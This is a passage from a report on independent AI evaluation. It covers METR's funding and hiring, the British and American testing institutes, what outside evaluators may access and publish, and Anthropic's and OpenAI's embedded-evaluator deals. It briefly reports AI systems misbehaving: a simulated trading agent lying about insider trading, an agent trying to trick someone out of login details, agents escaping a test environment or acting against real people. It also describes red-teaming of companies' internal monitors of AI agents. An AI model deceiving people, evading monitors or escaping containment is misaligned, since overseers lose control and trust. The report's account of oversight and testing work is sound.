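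### Who pays the evaluators

Donations pay for most of METR's work. The donors it names include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. METR also receives public money from the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. The AI Office pays for technical assistance, which makes up a small part of METR's income.

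METR has taken no money from AI companies, but it accepts what it describes as significant free use of their models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The New York Times described this as an exchange in which METR receives computing credits for helping to test the companies' models. METR's tests can keep a model working for hours and need many repetitions, so paying the ordinary price would take a meaningful share of its budget. Losing a developer's credits could make METR's work slower and more expensive, but would not bankrupt it.

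METR has tightened its rule on donations from AI company employees. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an appeal for donations that seems to date from 2025, Barnes said METR was open to gifts from individual employees, except senior decision-makers, and meant to keep such gifts below half of its funding. METR now accepts no donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Many of those employees are rich and some care deeply about safety, so METR has probably given up a lot of money to remove doubt about its independence.

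Most of the assessments that METR lists depend on cooperation with a developer. METR marks 19 of the 22 as partnerships, and the other three are tests of DeepSeek and Alibaba models, which anyone can download and run. Partnerships would make up a smaller share of METR's work as a whole, which also includes surveys, experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity, and tests of publicly available models that the list leaves out, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. But METR cannot easily test a model before release without an agreement with its developer.

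METR is also close to developers because it helped to propose frontier safety frameworks, has advised companies on writing them, and now reviews the risk reports that some frameworks require. It takes no fee for its assessments, and its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. But METR may still find it hard to conclude that the frameworks it helped to design don't work.

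Developers can also pay evaluators directly. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would bring in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour, and that it would fund their work itself because of the urgency. It added that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an evaluator that publishes an unfavourable report may wonder whether it will then lose business. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, fears that evaluators who depend on the companies for revenue will start "rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. He wants the government to license and oversee evaluators, and Fathom helped draft a bill in Congress that would provide for this.

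METR avoids this danger because its donors have no stake in whether a model passes. But it depends on their continued interest, and no customer or law guarantees replacement funding if they leave. Funding from Apollo's investors and Faculty's fees is more likely to grow with the industry, but it ties each evaluator's income to companies it may have to criticise.

### The shortage of qualified people

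Barnes told Business Insider in 2026 that METR had raised substantial funding but was having difficulty finding researchers. Business Standard repeats her account and adds that METR was then advertising salaries of up to $503,000. In her earlier appeal, she had also called hiring the central constraint on METR's work, but said that money limited it to some degree because pay at the AI developers was rising so fast. The new commitments should have eased the shortage of money, but they don't increase the number of experienced researchers.

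Barnes attributes the shortage of suitable people to what evaluators must now judge. METR checks developers' arguments that their models are safe, and these arguments increasingly depend on details of how a company trained a model and built its safeguards. Someone who can follow such an argument closely enough to find a flaw could usually work for the company that wrote it. METR says on its careers page that its base salaries are competitive with those of the top developers. But developers can also offer equity, which METR cannot do as a nonprofit, and in a fast-growing company equity may be worth more than the salary.

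In its report to supporters for March to June 2026, however, METR credits "strong interest from candidates" and donors' generosity for a series of good hires. These included researchers from leading doctoral programmes, contractors who became permanent staff, and operations and policy staff, among them an experienced chief operating officer. METR had reason to sound positive to its donors, just as Barnes had reason to stress a shortage to potential applicants. Both accounts can be true, since few of the hires described in the report are experienced researchers from frontier developers, the people for whom METR competes most directly with those companies. METR does sometimes recruit from them, and hired the economist Tom Cunningham from OpenAI in 2025.

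The shortage limits what evaluators can take on. Barnes called METR and its counterparts "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development, in a statement that Haggstrom quotes in *The situation we are in*. She said they could not build tests fast enough, read and answer all the developers' claims about safety, or carry out all the assessments that companies and governments were asking for. The size of METR's projects supports her judgement. Eight of the eleven contributors to Kinniment and colleagues' report on capabilities are listed among the technical staff on METR's website. That is nearly a third of the technical staff, at a time when METR was also reviewing Anthropic's risk report and testing OpenAI's monitoring.

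Even a small evaluator has to protect itself from attackers. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case. But as developers give it more confidential material, it becomes a more attractive target, and some of its few engineers have to work on security.

METR, the best-staffed independent evaluator, is far smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic, which employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. In late 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, over twice as many people as METR employs. For testing what models can do, however, METR's staff is comparable to a developer's own team. It is larger than Anthropic's Frontier Red Team was in September 2025, when that team had about 15 members. But METR has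 to divide its attention among several developers, and it can't call on thousands of colleagues when it needs help.

The demand for evaluators inside companies will stretch this capacity further. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October 2026. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and compared them with the teams of resident examiners who watch over large banks. Six companies have signed the White House accord of September 2026, which includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. If each company took in six researchers, they would need 36 in total, more than METR's entire listed technical staff.

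## Government testing institutes

A testing institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. Governments can employ evaluators without relying on donors or on the companies whose models they test, and they hold secret information about weapons and attackers that a nonprofit cannot easily get. Britain and the United States both announced institutes in November 2023, when Anthropic was still the only company with a frontier safety framework. The British institute has since grown, while the American one has a small budget, no permanent head and an uncertain role.

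### Britain's institute

The British government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023, before any company had published a framework. The taskforce prepared demonstrations for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, many of them with outside help, and the AI Safety Institute (2024) later described several. The security firm Trail of Bits assessed how much language models could help a novice carry out a cyberattack, and Faculty tested how easily users could get round a model's safeguards. METR showed an AI agent trying, and failing, to trick a volunteer into revealing his login details. Apollo Research showed a simulated trading agent that acted on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time and often lied about it afterwards.

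The institute stressed that these were demonstrations and not robust evaluations, but they show that the government's first testing capacity came partly from specialists who were already testing models.

At the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, the taskforce's successor. On the second day, several governments and the leading AI companies agreed that it was important to work together to test the next generation of models. Eastern Eye recalled in 2026 that critics had said the institute might slow innovation or repeat companies' existing work.

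Access to unreleased models came slowly. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let what is now the AI Security Institute test their systems before release. In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Anthropic and OpenAI both had frameworks by then, so if both were among the four, at least one company with a framework had not yet given the access it had promised. In May the institute confirmed that it had tested a frontier model before deployment and said the leading companies were now engaging with it.

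The AI Security Institute had two dozen researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 by May, when it also announced an office in San Francisco. Its website still listed "over 30 technical staff" in 2026, so its present size is unclear. The number of models it has tested is a better sign of growth. Its director reported in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that it had tested more than 30 models by December 2025.

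The institute took its present name in February 2025, a change Beaumont describes as a move to a more focused remit. Early on, it studied whether chatbots give teenagers different career advice depending on their sex and their parents' jobs. It has since concentrated more on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI systems that act against their users' intentions, although it still studies persuasion and other effects on society.

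In April 2024 the institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use. Beaumont reports that governments, companies and academics now use Inspect and its related tools. A new testing institute can therefore start with working software, though it still has to find the experts and obtain the models.

### The American centre

The Biden administration placed its AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August. By the end of the year the two institutes had published the results of joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

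President Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute survived, but the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it new priorities. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit those priorities.

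CAISI seemed to be expanding in May 2026. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than forty evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also called the centre the industry's main government contact for testing.

The centre's leadership was already unstable. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST is now also acting director.

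According to an Associated Press investigation from November 2026, carried in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, the centre had lost staff and changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two unnamed former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

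The centre needs the money. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Over six months of 2026, donors promised METR about seven times the centre's annual budget.

| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Published count of its work | More than 30 models tested by December 2025 | More than 40 evaluations completed by May 2026 |
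| Developers it works with | Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
| Leadership | Permanent director in December 2025 | Acting director in November 2026 |

The counts are not comparable, because an institute can evaluate one model several times. The American total is still surprisingly high for such a small budget. Experts from other agencies take part in the centre's evaluations, which may partly explain the high total.

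Some of its work still reaches the public through partners. In July 2026 the British institute published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It found that the model trailed the leading closed American models. Later that year Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions, developed with the centre, about chemistry knowledge that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about thirty models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a dangerous use. Scale withheld the data so that developers could not train their models on it, which makes the test more useful to a government.

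The centre's mandate has shrunk in testing for cyberattack capabilities, the area where testing has advanced furthest. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, directs several agencies to develop a secret process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and NIST has only a consulting role.

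This arrangement gives the job to the NSA, which knows far more about cyberattacks but publishes far less. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch its errors. She proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check its work, because they have the secure facilities and take no money from developers.

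The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the danger. The order also relies on existing budgets and does not specify what resources the measurement work will get.

### Europe and the wider network

The European Union's AI Office buys some of its technical expertise, including from METR. This lets the office question developers in areas where it has few specialists of its own, but hiring METR does not by itself train new evaluators. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI law also lets the office expect developers to give outsiders suitable access.

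Other countries, including Canada, Australia and Germany, have set up institutes or signed agreements with the British one. An international network of these bodies met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common testing practices. If its members adopted the same methods, they could compare results and divide the work, which would most help those that lack the resources to test for every kind of risk.

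### How a testing partnership works

Neither the British nor the American institute can require companies to submit models for testing, so each negotiates voluntary agreements with developers. The British institute says it selects models by how likely they are to have harmful capabilities, based partly on the computing power used to train them.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute published in October 2024, explains what the institute's evaluators need. They want both the version of the model that the company plans to release and a "helpful-only" version, which refuses less. They want to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further, because an attacker might find ways to do the same. They also ask for regular talks with the staff who know the model best, and for the company's own test results to compare with theirs.

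These are requests, and companies do not always grant them. NIST reports only that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards.

The institute asks companies not to record its tests, because a developer that knew the questions could prepare a model for them. It keeps commercially sensitive information from most of its own staff and uses code names for companies and for each exercise.

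Time before a launch is short, so the British institute designs its experiments and drafts the form of its report before the model arrives. It described three levels of testing:

- Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting.
- If those raise concerns, staff spend another one to two weeks drawing out the model's abilities by hand, with some help from outside experts.
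- The most serious cases call for full expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift trial, which can take several weeks.

The institute presented this as an ideal it was still working towards. Timing makes it difficult. If an automated test produces a worrying result late in the window, there may be no time before release for the slower test that would explain it. The institute has considered doing most of its work on an earlier, similar model, but it would then have to show that the two models were similar enough.

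The developer receives the results before release and decides what to do. The institute is not a regulator. It does not guarantee that its findings are accurate, certify any model as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. It publishes only some results, because others contain commercial secrets or information that would help an attacker. Officials still see the findings, and the AI Security Institute says this gives governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene".

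The American agreements of August 2024 did not provide for publishing results either, according to the Congressional Research Service. Newer agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret information about real threats but can tell the public even less.

A government can act more forcefully than its testing institute. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The centre's voluntary agreements did not include that power. A company that fears such an order has reason to cooperate with government testers, but also to be careful about what it shows them.

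### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The British institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows what a government evaluation can establish. The institute has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023 and has had to keep making its tests harder. It began by asking a chatbot questions, then set challenges in which a model must find information hidden in a computer system, and later built simulated company networks.

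One of these simulations, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from a first look at the network to full control of it. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On separate expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

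The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. It did not conclude that the model could attack well-defended ones. The simulation was easier than a real attack on a well-run company because it had no human defenders, had less protective software than many real networks, and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

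The results also understate the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached the institute's computing limit. An attacker with more money could let it run longer. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents the control systems of an industrial site. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

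In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the same model and reported that it finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to say that the success rate on "The Last Ones" had doubled. The "Cooling Tower" result is stronger evidence of a change, because no model had solved that simulation before. A company can therefore change what a model can do without announcing a new one, and a government that tests only the first version it is given may soon be relying on an outdated result.

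The test took specialised people, purpose-built networks and a lot of computing, so it is good evidence that at least one government can run demanding evaluations of its own. The institute acknowledged that undefended networks will soon be too easy to distinguish the best models, and it plans simulations with active monitoring and defenders to address this. It has since had to tighten the security of its tests, after agents in one of them acted against real people and organisations.

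### What governments asked for in Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to publish frameworks with thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. The frameworks were due before the following summit, in France. More organisations had signed by February 2025.

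Twenty-seven countries agreed to work together on testing and to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping someone build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

All of this was voluntary. Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary promises were enough, given the government's trouble getting access to models. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

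METR later counted twelve companies with published frameworks, only three of which had published one when the companies signed the commitment. Some of the other nine might have published one anyway, and a company already writing a framework would have found the commitment easy to sign. But a public commitment with a deadline probably led others to act, or to act sooner. Not every company kept it, since sixteen originally signed and METR counted only twelve with frameworks.

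The British institute then helped companies design frameworks and carry them out. In September 2024 it announced an invitation-only conference on the subject for companies and researchers. It also promoted safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records that in February 2025 the institute published papers on how safety cases could help developers put their frameworks into practice.

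This order of events counts against the claim that frameworks were the reason governments built testing capacity. The British taskforce was at work before the first framework was published, and both governments had announced institutes before OpenAI published the second in December 2023. By the time most companies had a framework, governments were already asking for them and testing models.

Influence ran in both directions, though. METR and Anthropic had worked out the idea of a framework before governments took it up, and METR was also supplying the British government with demonstrations. The institutes and the frameworks grew partly from the same worries and the same small group of experts, so each would probably have existed without the other. It is unclear how large the institutes would have become if companies had never adopted frameworks.

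### What frameworks gave the institutes

An institute that cannot block a release depends on others to act on its findings. A framework makes action more likely because the developer has promised to make a specific decision if a model shows a dangerous capability. The British evaluators could report that Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but that result alone does not determine whether Anthropic should delay the model, limit who can use it or add safeguards. If Anthropic has named a level of cyber ability at which it must do one of these things, the result is evidence about whether it must act.

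In 2024 the institute described clearly defined thresholds as part of a "gold standard" for decisions about developing and releasing models. It aimed to set in advance which test results would put a model above each threshold, and it called for a common standard on what should happen next. Companies' frameworks gave it a starting point. But it also began work on its own thresholds, with good reason, since using only the companies' thresholds would mean judging models by standards their developers had chosen.

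A framework can also make a developer want its models tested, especially when only a government has the knowledge to run the test, as with Anthropic's nuclear evaluations. Developers may want their safeguards tested too. The British institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks found dozens of weaknesses, including new general ways to bypass a model's protections. A company whose policy requires those protections to hold has a strong interest in learning of such weaknesses before an attacker does.

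It is harder to establish how much this has mattered in practice. All five companies with American agreements have frameworks, but they are also among the largest developers, which governments would probably have approached anyway. NIST attributed the terms of the current agreements to the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI plan. Beaumont attributes developers' continued cooperation to the quality of his institute's tests. Neither mentions frameworks, though both have reason to stress their own part.

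OpenAI's behaviour fits the argument better. In 2026 it urged policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, which suggests at least one developer wants a capable government tester. OpenAI's framework may be one reason, but the company may also prefer dealing with one federal body to dealing with many regulators.

The joint test of Kimi K3 shows that governments can also evaluate a model whose developer was not among the twelve companies with frameworks. But that developer had published no commitment to act on the results. Frameworks thus seem to have mattered more for what companies do with the findings than for whether governments test models.

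## What outside evaluators may see and publish

METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023, but it later asked people not to call this work an audit. Confidentiality agreements left it with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would inform a release. It could use several early versions of GPT-4 but could not train them further. It never had the released version, which handled longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that a reliable judgement would require testing the final model and letting the evaluators train it. Barnes later said in an interview that she would not call anything METR had done up to then meaningful oversight.

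METR's staff knew how to run the tests but could not say much about the model the public was about to use. One of them thought the companies' reluctance to share access and information limited evaluation more than METR's size or expertise did. An Anthropic employee, however, said he knew of no outsider who could yet carry out a real audit. Both may have been right, since evaluators can hardly learn to audit a developer until a developer gives them access.

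### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What an evaluator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get the model to do |
| Model without safeguards | What someone could do after stealing the model or defeating its protections |
| Raw reasoning text | Whether the model seems to have noticed the test or held back |
| Training records and earlier versions | How a behaviour arose and whether training rewarded it |
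| Internal documents and staff interviews | Whether the company's argument for safety fits its own evidence |
| Monitoring systems | Whether the company would catch a model that misbehaves |
| Access like an employee's | Whether the company does what it says, and what it has not thought to disclose |

Evaluators who test a model through a public interface often can't tell whether it was unable to do a task or refused to do it. Testing a version without safeguards removes most of that doubt. It also shows what capabilities a thief would gain by stealing the model's weights, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

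Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. An evaluator who reads the raw text can look for signs that the model recognised a test or decided to underperform. This works only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer, so METR has argued that developers should keep it readable and faithful.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR was studying the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes. It could not have studied this through a public interface, because some of the models were not publicly available.

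Tests of a finished model can reveal bad behavior without revealing its cause. To find the cause, an evaluator needs checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, and records of what the training rewarded. If a model learned to deceive because deception scored better in training, the next model may learn to deceive too.

Documents and interviews let an evaluator judge a company's reasoning as well as its model. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model secretly works against its developer. METR reviewed it using internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns a later Anthropic report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR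 could therefore compare Anthropic's public argument with unpublished evidence. But that evidence came from Anthropic, so METR might have missed a problem that was not in the documents or raised by employees.

A developer can also let outsiders review its methods without giving them access to the model. OpenAI lists methodology reviews among its forms of outside assessment. METR did one for gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released publicly, and made recommendations about the company's own experiments. Such a review can find flaws in a test's design, but the reviewer has to rely on the company's account of the results.

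Direct access to a safeguard gives evaluators better evidence than a description of it. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October it described a similar exercise at OpenAI, with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises revealed vulnerabilities that were new to the companies' defenders or to the field. Evaluators who only interviewed staff about the monitoring might have found none of them, because staff cannot describe weaknesses they don't know about.

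Employee-like access goes further still. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it lets outsiders watch models develop during training, follow decisions about them, talk directly to staff and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. They can find problems they wouldn't have known to ask about.

### How Anthropic's terms changed

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. When Amodei proposed the idea on 12 September 2026, he said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

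In private, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. They feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators might take those secrets to rivals. The Reuters article, published in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, says the parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Because so few people are qualified to do this work, the second measure would make evaluators harder to find.

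Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

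By 8 October Anthropic's position had softened, according to one of Reuters' sources. A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrowly defined kinds of redaction, and METR can question these publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

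Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the need is great enough. The article also says that other METR researchers who work with Anthropic cannot see the embedded team's material. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also stops the team from showing a puzzling result to most of its colleagues at METR.

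METR is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that helped test Opus 4, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. Some caution makes sense, because a careless report on biological weapons could help someone make one. But a rule against publishing dangerous details would address that risk, while a right of approval would also let Anthropic block conclusions that are merely embarrassing.

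Outside evaluators may receive more material than they have time to review. Krell, the security specialist who doubted that six people could audit Anthropic, expects them to receive as much as employees do. In Global Security Mag, he predicted that reading it while designing their own tests would take up most of their capacity, and that some of the material would go unreviewed. He said that in security audits of large organisations, he had seen small teams find real problems only in the areas they had time to reach.

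### Reading the private version

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show why the right to publish matters. In a review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged five of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained only commercially sensitive material. METR concluded that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it qualified this conclusion for some of the information in one passage. Readers who couldn't see the passages therefore still had an outsider's opinion of their contents.

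METR's November 2026 review was less comfortable for Anthropic. In its public August report, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

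Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate but sounded more certain than the company was about one of its warning signs. The public learned this because METR had read both versions and could say how they differed. But the underlying evidence remained mostly redacted, so readers have to trust METR's calculation much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's summary.

These reviews show that METR will publish an awkward finding about a company whose cooperation it needs. They are not a test of the new terms, because they began before METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices.

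### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. All four can use some of the resources available to OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each assessment requires. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "deep access" and calling this a first phase, with more embedded work to follow.

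| Evaluator | Developer | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; METR can dispute redactions in public |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Model behaviour and safeguards | More limited rights than METR's |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Covert behaviour and its detection; six people for four months | Two reports, with confidential material removed |
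| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | OpenAI's standard practice is to redact confidential material |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | Will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's assignment is the most clearly defined. It will assess four claims:

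1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not draw out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo can investigate the first claim only with training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and the third only with logs of internal use. With only the finished model, it could test just the second claim and part of the fourth.

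OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. According to Apollo's terms, as quoted by thezvi, Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report this and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

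The rule guards against publishing an employee's mistake as fact. It also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way, such as an engineer's account of a warning that managers ignored and nobody wrote down. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

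METR's assignment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, sample checkpoints and examine OpenAI's monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two have provisionally agreed on a second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope. So far, METR's remit at OpenAI is narrower than at Anthropic, where it can judge how the company handles incidents and whether its practices match its promises.

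Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI runs on its models' alignment after training. Both sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results inform release decisions. Without that information, Transluce could find that the tests are good but not know whether the results affect those decisions.

### Altman's pledge and three dismissals

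Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators with employee-level access. thezvi welcomes the four agreements but does not think they fulfil the pledge. The engagements are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's assignment "extremely narrow", though he considers the collaborations a reasonable first step.

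OpenAI presents the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which commits it to less than Altman promised. It says it developed the procedures with the evaluators' input, to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a test environment, so it has good reason to be careful about who can reach its systems. But Anthropic faces similar risks and gave METR much more access. On the terms announced so far, OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge, although it could still do so in a later phase.

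Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the beginning of October, also see the agreements as a retreat. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property.

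OpenAI says that all three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also says that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and included a breach of trust that the researchers had not mentioned. OpenAI has not publicly explained that breach, so outsiders cannot tell which account is correct. The researchers may have broken a rule that any company would enforce, and OpenAI may also have enforced it more strictly against critics.

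In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to support open discussion between those evaluators and its own safety staff. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Balesni had feared that the company would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR, but it has not. The researchers' warning about a chilling effect is more plausible. Evaluators learn much from employees who volunteer information. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders may answer only the question asked.

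Balesni also said that in his last week at OpenAI, outside evaluators were negotiating with the company for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the negotiations were needed after Altman's public promise, and said nobody had a good answer.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays

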